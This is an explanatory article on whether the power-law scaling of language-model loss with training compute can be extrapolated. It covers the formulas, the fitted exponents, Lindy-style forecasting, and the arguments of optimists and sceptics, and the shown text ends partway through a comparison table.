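# Power-law scaling of machine learning with compute: the historical record and how far it can be extrapolated

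## What a power law in compute is, and what is in dispute

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in a resource shrinks the error by the same percentage. Researchers have found this pattern in translation, image recognition and speech recognition, and since about 2020 it has guided the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The pattern is empirical, and nobody has derived it from first principles for a real language model. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by about 24 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since the 1950s. People disagree about whether the pattern will hold for many more, and about how much it would matter if it did.

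### Models, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the study that made the subject famous, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, and the amount of data, D, is the number of tokens it trains on.

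Loss is the model's average prediction error on text held back from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average over many tokens is called the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and is measured in nats per token. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3 is about as good as narrowing the choice to 20 equally likely tokens.

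Loss figures from different datasets are not comparable. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. Kaplan and colleagues measured a different model on web pages, so the gap between their figures and GPT-4's does not measure progress.

Training uses gradient descent to find parameters that make the loss low. The parameters start at random values. A program runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss, and uses calculus to find the gradient, which lists how much a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another batch. Kaplan and colleagues typically took 250,000 such steps. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or arithmetic, so anything the model learns about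 them comes from adjusting its parameters to lower the loss.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at roughly 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, an increase of about seventyfold each time.

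The same amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data. The split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. A scaling law in compute normally assumes a split close to this one, so a run with a bad split will have a higher loss than the law predicts.

### The formula and its rivals

The general form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

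where L is the loss after training with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because the data are partly unpredictable: no amount of training reveals what name a novelist will give to the next character. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. A sets the height of the curve, and depends on the units of compute and on how good the training methods are. The exponent α sets the steepness. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α).

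Taking logarithms, as Zhao (2026) does in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C. This is a straight line with slope −α, which is why scaling plots have logarithmic axes. The line is straight only if one subtracts E, because the total loss L flattens as it approaches that floor.

Exponential and logarithmic curves are easy to confuse with a power law. Under exponential decay, each added unit of compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss, while under a logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed amount. In the table below, with E set to zero, all three curves start at a loss of 3.00 and have the same loss after the first tenfold increase.

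| Compute | Power law (α = 0.05) | Logarithm | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 2.35 | 0.85 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 2.02 | about 0 |
| 10^6× | 1.50 | 1.04 | about 0 |
| 10^9× | 1.06 | 0.06 | about 0 |
| 10^12× | 0.75 | −0.92 | about 0 |

If loss fell exponentially with compute, it would be close to zero within three orders of magnitude. A logarithmic curve falls below zero a little after nine orders, which is impossible for this kind of loss, so it can only describe a limited range. But after three orders it is still within 5 percent of the power law, so someone with a short, noisy run of data could not easily tell the two apart.

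The exponential is much easier to rule out. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on ordinary text and on random walks across graphs, then fitted the loss with both a power law and an exponential. Against the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponential's in every case. Against model size, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. These fits use data and model size, not compute directly, but the researchers also found that compute-optimal loss follows a power law above a floor.

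### What an exponent of 0.05 means

Kaplan and colleagues fitted compute-optimal loss with no floor at all, so E = 0, and found α = 0.050. The arithmetic is short:

- Tenfold compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of 11 percent.
- Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million.
- Twenty-four orders of magnitude divide the loss by 10^(0.05 × 24) = 10^1.2, or about 16.

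The gains also shrink in absolute terms. The fitted formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats for one petaflop-day of compute (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP), 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.29 nats, and the second lowers it by 0.26 but takes ten times as much additional compute.

The usual chart makes it hard to see how slowly loss falls as compute grows. Plotting software clips and stretches the axes so that the line runs from corner to corner, and Forethought points out that the visible slope then carries no information. In the best-known chart from 2020, the horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis about half of one. The loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises from 10^(−7) to 10^(−1) petaflop-days, a millionfold increase. If a factor of ten took up the same length on both axes, the line would slope down at about three degrees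 and look flat to most people.

On the logarithmic horizontal axis, the last tenfold increase in compute takes up no more room than the first, although it accounts for 90 percent of the range in FLOP. Small vertical gaps also correspond to large differences in compute. With α = 0.05, a loss 1 percent above the line is equivalent to wasting nearly a fifth of the compute, and a loss 5 percent above it to wasting more than 60 percent. A bend too slight to notice by eye may therefore correspond to a lot of wasted compute. The formula does not determine how valuable a lower loss is.

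The figure of 0.05 also assumes that E, the floor on the loss, is zero, which cannot be literally true of text. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss". The exponent depends heavily on where it flattens. In a survey of published fits, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds exponents near 0.05 in nearly every study that leaves out the floor. The exponent usually quoted for DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study is about 0.154, but it describes the reducible loss above a floor of 1.69 nats. A plain power law fitted to the same data gives about 0.05. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent more than twofold.

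Two exponents that differ by a factor of three can describe nearly the same curve over a limited range of compute if only one of the curves has a floor. Take a model with a loss of 2.69. With a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.154, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.18. With no floor and an exponent of 0.05, it lowers the loss to 2.14. After a millionfold increase, the predictions are 1.81 with the floor and 1.35 without it. The loss with the floor can never halve, because it cannot fall below 1.69, and after 24 orders of magnitude the two predictions are 1.69 and 0.17.

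Data from a modest range do not determine the floor precisely. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that the exponent fitted to its own training runs ranges from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how high a floor the fit allows. Even a developer as large as OpenAI reports that it does not know the inherent entropy of its own evaluation data, which is the floor E.

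### Three claims that people run together

The claim that training compute has grown by about 24 orders of magnitude describes inputs (chips, budgets and running time). One could establish it without measuring a loss, so it is not itself evidence for a scaling law, though it is sometimes presented that way.

Experiments provide good evidence that loss has followed a power law over some part of that range. Kaplan and colleagues report that their relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, which is a very long run for an empirical formula but only a third of the full 24. Over those eight orders, a loss with an exponent of 0.05 falls by a factor of only 2.5.

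The claim that a single law covers all 24 orders of magnitude is much stronger, and nobody has measured such a law. Early systems did different tasks and used different measures of error, so there is no single loss to plot from the 1950s to now. For language, the claim fails even in theory. Extrapolated to lower compute, the 2020 formula reaches 10.8 nats, the loss from assigning equal probability to every token, at around 5 × 10^7 FLOP. Below that, it predicts models that do worse than blind guessing, yet the record of training compute starts several orders of magnitude lower still. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the power law as a middle regime between an early plateau, where the model can do no better than a best guess, and the irreducible loss.

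Even the middle of the curve may not follow a single power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits its runs more closely with the sum of two power laws, one with an exponent of about 0.21 that dominates at small scale and one with an exponent of about 0.03 that takes over at larger scale. It suggests that the familiar exponent of 0.05 may be an average of the two. If the exponent stayed at 0.03 from here on and the floor were negligible, halving the loss would take about ten billion times the compute rather than a million. I would not put much weight on that number, because the runs span only about four orders of magnitude and a formula with two extra parameters will nearly always fit better.

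The remaining claim is that the middle stretch continues well past the largest runs so far. Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the data. If the exponent is 0.050 give or take 0.005, the predicted loss is uncertain by about 2 percent at two orders of magnitude beyond the data and by about 12 percent at ten. These figures assume that the law keeps the same form, but Zhao regards scaling laws as local regularities that can fail when a new bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of good data.

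One view is that the trend should be extrapolated, because loss has kept falling as developers have scaled up. OpenAI extrapolates from recent progress that losses somewhat below today's will bring further "transformative capabilities". Another view is that the trend will bend, because smooth scaling is conditional. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes smooth scaling as a regime that appeared only after researchers had pushed back a series of bottlenecks, and the next bottleneck could end it. A third view is that the trend may hold but bring little benefit. The philosopher Toby Ord complained to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that what is holding is "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

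## The case for extending the trend

The expectation that more compute will keep producing better systems is older than the scaling laws of 2020. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton describes how, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs built on researchers' understanding of the problem eventually lost to more general methods that used far more computation. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially, so methods that can use more of it do better in the long run. Gains from handcrafted knowledge eventually plateau, while search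 and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily".

The essay's claim is about which methods work best, and it could be true even if error fell much more slowly than under a power law. The essay contains no curve or exponent.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3, made a bolder claim about neural networks. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, though they can then scale each part up.

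Branwen had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3, with 175 billion, stayed on the trend. Using GPT-3's formula, Branwen calculated that a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, or nearly 30 percent. The essay compares this with a halving between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it gives GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3) and GPT-3's in nats (1.73). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was only about a quarter, and the two losses were also measured on different text. The predicted fall was therefore about as large as the previous one, but it required a thousandfold increase in compute rather than a seventyfold one.

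Another reason to expect the curve to keep falling, according to Branwen, is that a model always has something harder left to learn. A model learning to predict text first picks up letter frequencies, which cut its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning spelling brings the error down to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words brings it to just under 3. After that the gains are tiny, because the remaining errors are rare. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen estimated that human readers have an error of about 0.7 bits, more than 0.4 bits lower than the models, and argued that the gap consisted of things like common sense and reasoning. But Branwen had long found the argument "too much like a magic trick". There might not be enough text, or the models might have to grow by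 100 orders of magnitude.

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the case through a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer argues mainly that performance has improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude, so we should expect the same of the next eight. The Believer adds that if deep learning had a hard ceiling, it should have appeared before models developed common sense and early reasoning, and sees no reason for a limit to fall just between mediocre and advanced reasoning. The Believer also doesn't think the lack of a theory matters much, since people built steam engines long before they understood thermodynamics, and chipmakers have kept Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) going for decades although no law of physics requires it.

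Patel favored the Believer's side 70 to 30, but he was judging whether scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce human-level AI by 2040. A continued power law is neither necessary nor sufficient for that outcome.

Leaders of the largest laboratories make similar claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He called the scaling laws behind this "accurate over many orders of magnitude". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he still believed a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little next to compute, broad data, long training and an objective that can keep scaling.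 Amodei said that pretraining was still bringing gains and that the same pattern had appeared in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results from mid-2023 made him confident that this kind of training would scale.

These people have seen results that outsiders have not, but they also have a financial interest in the forecast, as Patel's Skeptic complains. Some of what they describe is not a power law. Amodei's reinforcement learning curves are "log-linear", meaning that a score on a mathematics contest, for example, rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in training. Such a curve has to flatten, because no score can exceed 100 percent. Sutton, in Patel's paraphrase, objects that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions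 of dollars' worth of data and compute to learn to use Excel, and that the laboratories are therefore scaling the wrong thing.

### The argument as premises

Put together, the case is:

1. The pattern has lasted through changes of hardware, architecture and task.
2. Nothing in the pattern picks out a special scale at which it should stop.
3. People have repeatedly forecast an end to it, and they have been wrong.
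4. If a trend has run for a long time and nobody knows why it should stop, its past length is a guide to its future length.

So the default forecast is that the trend will continue, and anyone who expects it to bend should explain what will cause the bend. This forecast applies only to loss. A sceptic's essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, lists continued loss scaling as only the first premise in the argument that language models lead to human-level AI.

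Premise 1 is an empirical claim that could mean either that the same line continues whatever the architecture, or that researchers found a new architecture each time the old line bent. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the second reading in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He lists landmarks from the neural networks of the 1950s to the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue after old ones stopped turning scale into results efficiently. This is encouraging for AI progress in general, but it means accepting that individual curves have bent and that the forecast depends on further inventions.

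Premise 2 is theoretical. A pure power law looks the same at every scale, but this is a property of the formula, and the data may not follow it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that smooth scaling needs data with "almost a continuous curriculum of harder and rarer features", and a dataset could run out of them. A power law above a floor does not look the same at every scale, because once the reducible loss is small compared with the floor, more compute hardly changes the total.

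Premise 3 has plenty of historical support. Branwen recalls eminent researchers explaining between 2014 and 2016 why brute force could not work. In the blog post *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admits that he did not expect what scaling neural networks achieved, and says that hardly anyone else did. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander collects similar failed predictions from other fields. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would too. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a levelling curve to a measure of AI capabilities, and the next model released did not follow it.

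These examples suffer from a selection effect, though, because a list of trends that continued past their predicted end leaves out those that stopped as predicted. Alexander also gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, partly because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. The optimists' record of prediction is also weaker than it looks. When asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear when they did, Branwen answered, "Not that I know of".

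### From past length to future length

Premise 4 is a rule of inference, and most of the long-range forecast rests on it. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a version in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose that you come across something at a random moment in its life. There is an even chance that you are in the first half, in which case at least as much lies ahead as behind. More generally, the probability that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is

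P = 1/(1 + Y)

The same idea is also called Lindy's law. Alexander applies it to AI by measuring the trend in years. Dating the scaling era from 2019 gives it an even chance of lasting at least about seven more years and a 22 percent chance of ending in less than two.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the rule can apply to quantities other than time if a suitable mechanism generates them. Suppose we measure the trend in orders of magnitude of compute. If it has lasted for 24, the rule gives it even odds of lasting for another 24 (Y = 1). The table gives the odds for other distances. It also shows how the odds change if we count only the eight orders of magnitude over which Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, or if we count raw FLOP instead of orders of magnitude.

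| Past length of the trend | 1 more order | 2 more | 8 more | 24 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 orders of magnitude | 96% | 92% | 75% | 50% |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 89% | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| The same record, counted in FLOP | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10^8 | 1 in 10^24 |

Patel's Believer thinks a trend that has held for eight orders of magnitude "will be reliable for the next 8". Gott's rule gives that a 50% probability.

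A second argument gives almost the same numbers without assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment. Ord traces it to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, replacing each one. Here each order of magnitude is a draw, and a black ball means that the trend breaks. If every mixture was equally likely at the start and all 24 draws so far were white, the chance that the next is black is 1 in 26. The chance of 24 more whites is 25/49, or 51 percent. The urn's contents stay the same throughout, but each white ball is evidence against the mixtures with many black balls.

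### What the rule takes for granted

The physicist Carlton Caves attacks Gott's reasoning at length in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that in a large group of things picked without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But once you know how old a particular thing is, the forecast depends on what you already believed about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves picked six dogs more than ten years old and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

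Gott's best evidence for his rule is that its 95 percent ranges were right for 94.55 percent of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, as he reports in *Space Longevity*. This does not show that the rule works for scaling, because the leaders were a large group picked without regard to age, while scaling is a single trend whose age we know. Caves concludes that the rule is the best bet only when we can identify no natural timescale for how long something lasts.

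Training compute has natural scales, such as the world's supply of electricity, money and text. Unless hardware gets cheaper, each further order of magnitude costs about ten times as much as the one before. If the risk of the trend stopping rises in proportion to the cost, it grows exponentially with the number of orders of magnitude, and Ord shows that the Lindy effect disappears when risk grows that fast. Even a constant risk matters if we are sure it is not tiny. If every order of magnitude carries at least a 5 percent chance of a break, the chance that the trend continues for 24 more is at most 29 percent, however long the record. These limits threaten the supply of compute more directly than the power law, which could still hold for models that nobody can afford to train.

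The choice of axis matters even more. If the record is measured in FLOP instead of orders of magnitude, the last tenfold increase makes up 90 percent of it, so the rule gives only a 10 percent chance of another. Gott's argument gives no reason to prefer either axis. The record counts heavily against the FLOP version, which would have given the trend only a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting through the eight orders of magnitude that Kaplan and colleagues covered. The logarithmic version makes sense if obstacles are about equally common in each order of magnitude, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

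The rule also needs a single process with a definite starting point. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* finds that training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every 6 months afterwards, and that a separate group of very large models split off around 2015. Seventy past years would suggest seventy more, which is about 13 orders of magnitude at the old rate and 42 at the newer one, rather than 24. Alexander faces the same difficulty, since counting from the transformer gives nine more years until a comparable advance and counting from modern deep learning gives sixteen. If the record is a series of separate processes, the count should restart at the latest change.

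The 24 orders of magnitude also aren't 24 successful tests of the power law, because they measure compute, not loss. A forecast of loss should start from the second row of the table, which gives the trend an 80 percent chance of continuing for two more orders of magnitude and a 25 percent chance of continuing for 24 more.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is optimistic about the shorter of those distances, "a couple more orders of magnitude". Lambert's reasons, which have little to do with Lindy's law, are that laboratories can check the curve with smaller experiments before they commit the money, and that a bend would probably show up as a gradual slowing rather than a sudden break. Nobody could try even a few steps of a far larger run on today's machines, and Lambert calls speculation about such runs "largely a philosophical exercise".

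## The case for expecting the trend to bend

Most sceptics accept the measured curves but dispute how far they can be extrapolated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, argued in 2024 that people had misread the research on scaling, and that projecting the trend over many more orders of magnitude was "baseless speculation". They thought developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which by one definition is AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person.

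The sceptics' main observation is that you can't tell from a trend line when it is about to level off. Chipmakers raised processor clock speeds for decades and then stopped in the 2000s, because going faster had become expensive and the processor was no longer what limited a computer's performance. Someone with only a chart of past speeds could not have predicted this. But the same point weakens any forecast of a plateau, since sceptics can't tell from the line that the end is near. They also need other evidence, such as the supply of text or the cost of chips.

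Narayanan and Kapoor have applied this even to news that favoured their view. In late 2024, TIME described a series of reports that the leading companies were getting diminishing returns from scaling, including one that an unreleased OpenAI model, Orion, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor replied that it was premature to declare scaling dead. A company might hold back a larger model because the training run had technical problems, or because the model was not much better than GPT-4. Only the second reason would point to a bend, and the bend would be in the model's capabilities rather than its loss. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they gave a similar warning to readers who had changed their minds because GPT-5 disappointed them.

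### Falling loss and growing ability

Some of the sceptics' arguments would hold even if loss kept falling. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about what it can do. Larger models have kept gaining new abilities, but the two see no regularity that would justify expecting this to continue indefinitely. They suspect that models mostly learn tasks represented in their training data. If so, more data will stop helping once there are no new tasks left for it to add.

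In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT appeared, AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argues that matching people at predicting the next word is not enough, because even GPT-1 predicted it better than people do but answered questions worse. Skalse also doubts that training a model to write unsurprising internet text would teach it to do original research.

A commenter on the essay replied that internet text includes people reasoning, forming hypotheses and analysing experiments, so a program that predicts the text well enough may have to do these things too. Skalse answered that an enormous collection of shallow rules might be enough, just as search was enough for superhuman chess, which many people had thought would require abstract plans. The sceptics have since become somewhat less sceptical about AI's abilities. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground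 between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, expect existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028, but they also expect AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

### Methods that worked and then stopped

Skalse's other arguments do bear on whether the curve will bend. In machine learning, a method often solves part of a problem but can't be pushed to solve the rest. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no questions, can reach 45 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but can't reach 99 percent. The search method that beat every human at chess could not do the same at Go. Skalse compares scaling to a plan for reaching the moon by ladder that relies on a ladder's height rising in proportion to the material put into it.

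The ladder is a weak analogy, because we know independently why a very tall ladder would fail. Nobody has found an equivalent weakness in neural networks within the measured range. Decision trees are a better example. In the comments, Skalse asked why almost nobody expects AGI from a sufficiently large random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), since its performance also improves with data. The commenter thought it possible but less likely than with neural networks, partly because nobody had shown scaling laws for random forests extending as far. The main difference between the two methods is then how far their scaling has been measured.

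Skalse's most useful example is a program that stores all its training text in a lookup table, finds the current passage there, and predicts whatever came next. If the passage is missing, it guesses at random. With enough text, its loss would fall to the irreducible loss, so loss can keep falling with scale even in a system that nobody would build. There are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but a table built from Llama 3's training text would still almost never contain a long passage from new text.

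So the case for scaling has to show how fast models improve with scale, as well as that they improve. Optimists can answer that Kaplan and colleagues measured this rate across eight orders of magnitude. Their measurement meets the lookup-table objection, although the rate they found is slow.

Skalse also gives reasons why neural networks might reach a limit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anyone who can represent a blue block on a red block can also represent a red block on a blue one, and that this requires mental representations whose parts recombine, as words do in sentences. Gradient descent may not produce such representations. A simple network that learns to copy odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. GPT-3 could play chess but struggled with a maze of about five locations described in words, which suggested to Skalse that it had memorised many chess positions instead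 of learning to search. Developers also did not know how to keep training a model on new material without making it forget old material.

The commenter replied that most of these arguments would also imply that humans are not generally intelligent, since the firing of neurons looks no more like grammar than matrix multiplication does, and people forget things too. Skalse responded that the brain probably does not learn by gradient descent from a blank start, and a limit on one system need not apply to the other. This is fair, but it makes the argument a claim about what gradient descent can learn, which experiments can test. By the end of 2024, Narayanan and colleagues were reporting that OpenAI's o1 model did better than the company's earlier GPT-4o at mathematics, coding and planning in toy worlds. OpenAI had given o1 extra training to reason at length before answering, so its results do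 not show what pretraining alone would have achieved. Skalse did not think any of the ten arguments in the essay strongly refuted scaling.

### What has to keep working

People who train large models have a more practical reason to expect trouble. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, published in August 2026, the researcher Beren Millidge says that scaling definitely works, but only while several conditions hold together:

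- The objective must keep rewarding a more accurate model of the data. Next-token prediction does this, because a model can lower its loss only by predicting better. A model that sorts pictures into categories can often do well while ignoring most of what is in them.
- The data must not run out of patterns to learn. If the data are too simple, the model learns everything in them, and if they are too random, there is nothing to learn.
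- The architecture must be able to express those patterns and must stay numerically stable as it grows. In a random network, the size of the signals grows with the square root of the width unless designers compensate.
- The optimizer, which turns gradients into changes in the parameters, must keep lowering the loss. Millidge thinks that large-scale training became possible only with an optimizer called Adam, and that plain gradient descent would usually fail.
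- The infrastructure must let thousands of chips work together, with good settings and without serious bugs.

Some bugs can stay hidden until a model is large. For example, a programming mistake may leak a trace of the next token into the input from which the model is supposed to predict it. A small model lacks the capacity to find or use the leak, so its results look normal. A larger model learns to rely on it, and the training run collapses in a way that baffles its developers. This counts against Lambert's trust in smaller experiments.

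If each of the five conditions independently has a 1 percent chance of failing in each further order of magnitude, the chance that all five hold for eight more orders is 0.99^40, or 67 percent. If the chance of failure is 5 percent, it drops to 13 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that nobody repairs a condition that fails. In practice, developers have repaired a great deal. They found ways to keep signals stable in deep networks and to choose settings for a large model from tests on a small one. A bend caused by a bad optimizer may therefore be temporary. A shortage of learnable patterns would be harder to fix, because improving the training process doesn't supply new data.

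Millidge also notes that nobody now pretrains language models on web text the way the Chinchilla study did. Developers choose data to match the skills they want, and much recent progress came from this. The trend that has continued is therefore not a single curve for one kind of model trained on one dataset.

### Power laws with bends in them

If conditions fail and developers repair them, loss might follow a series of power laws joined by bends. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves, adapted from one that astrophysicists use. With one bend, it is

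y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, and x is compute, data or whatever else is growing. The constant a is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve. Well before the bend, the large bracket is close to 1 and the reducible part of y follows an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well after it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, so the curve becomes flatter if c₁ is negative and steeper if it is positive. The bend is centred on x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. About four fifths of the change in slope happens within f orders of magnitude of d on either side. Each further bend multiplies the power law by another bracket with its own c, d and f.

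With enough bends, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it to the smaller scales in each dataset and tested its predictions at larger ones, along with those of four older formulas. It gave the best predictions on 69 percent of image classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 percent for the best of the older formulas. They also fitted it to results from robotics, speech recognition, game-playing programs and many other areas. In one case, it accurately predicted performance at scales more than 100,000 times larger than any it was fitted to.

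The advantage was much smaller for language-model loss, the quantity discussed here. Five of the curves showed how this loss changed as the amount of data increased. A plain power law missed the held-out points by 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Adding a floor reduced the errors to 0.03 to 0.17 percent, and the broken law's errors were 0.04 to 0.10 percent. The floor therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the plain power law. Bends mattered more for scores on particular tasks. Some abilities do follow a regular curve once it has started to turn, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor.

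Caballero and colleagues concluded that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. They trained a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included results from at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed points from 415 examples, where the bend occurs.

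The formula shows why a bend can be hard to detect in advance. Suppose that loss follows x^(−0.05), where x is compute relative to some starting point, and bends toward x^(−0.01) around x = 10^12, with f = 1 and no floor. The bracket is then (1 + x/10^12)^0.04. At x = 10^8, four orders of magnitude before the bend, it equals 1.000004, so a laboratory would have to measure loss to within a few parts per million to detect the change. Even at 10^11, the loss is only 0.4 percent above the original power law. A very gradual bend would give more warning, since with f = 4 the loss would already be 1.5 percent above the original power law at 10^8.

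*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several inputs that change at once, such as model size, data, training steps and the learning rate (the size of each step in gradient descent). The point where the curve for one input bends can depend on the other inputs. Separate terms describe what happens when a single input limits performance, when the model overfits by training repeatedly on the same data, and when a setting such as the learning rate is too high. For example, if the model keeps growing but the data do not, the loss stops falling at a level set by the amount of data.

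The new formula made the best predictions on 61 percent of image tasks and 89 percent of language tasks. Earlier formulas for several inputs were not the best on any task. On the loss data from the Chinchilla study, the standard formula had an error of 1.7 percent and the new one 0.4 percent. Flexibility alone does not explain the gain, because three simplified versions that could fit the same range of curves usually predicted less well. But on a puzzle in which a network must discover which 4 of 40 binary digits matter, Caballero and colleagues again found that they could predict past a break only when some of their data lay close to it.

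### Two curves through the same points

A floor on the loss can mislead a forecaster as badly as a hidden break. Let x again be compute relative to a starting point where the loss is 1. One curve is a pure power law, x^(−0.05). Another, 0.2 + 0.8·x^(−0.0758), has a steeper exponent but never falls below 0.2. The table compares both with the broken law from the example above.

| Compute (x) | Pure power law | Power law with a floor | Break at 10^12 |
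|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10^4 | 0.631 | 0.598 | 0.631 |
| 10^8 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| 10^12 | 0.251 | 0.299 | 0.258 |
| 10^16 | 0.158 | 0.249 | 0.229 |
| 10^24 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.191 |

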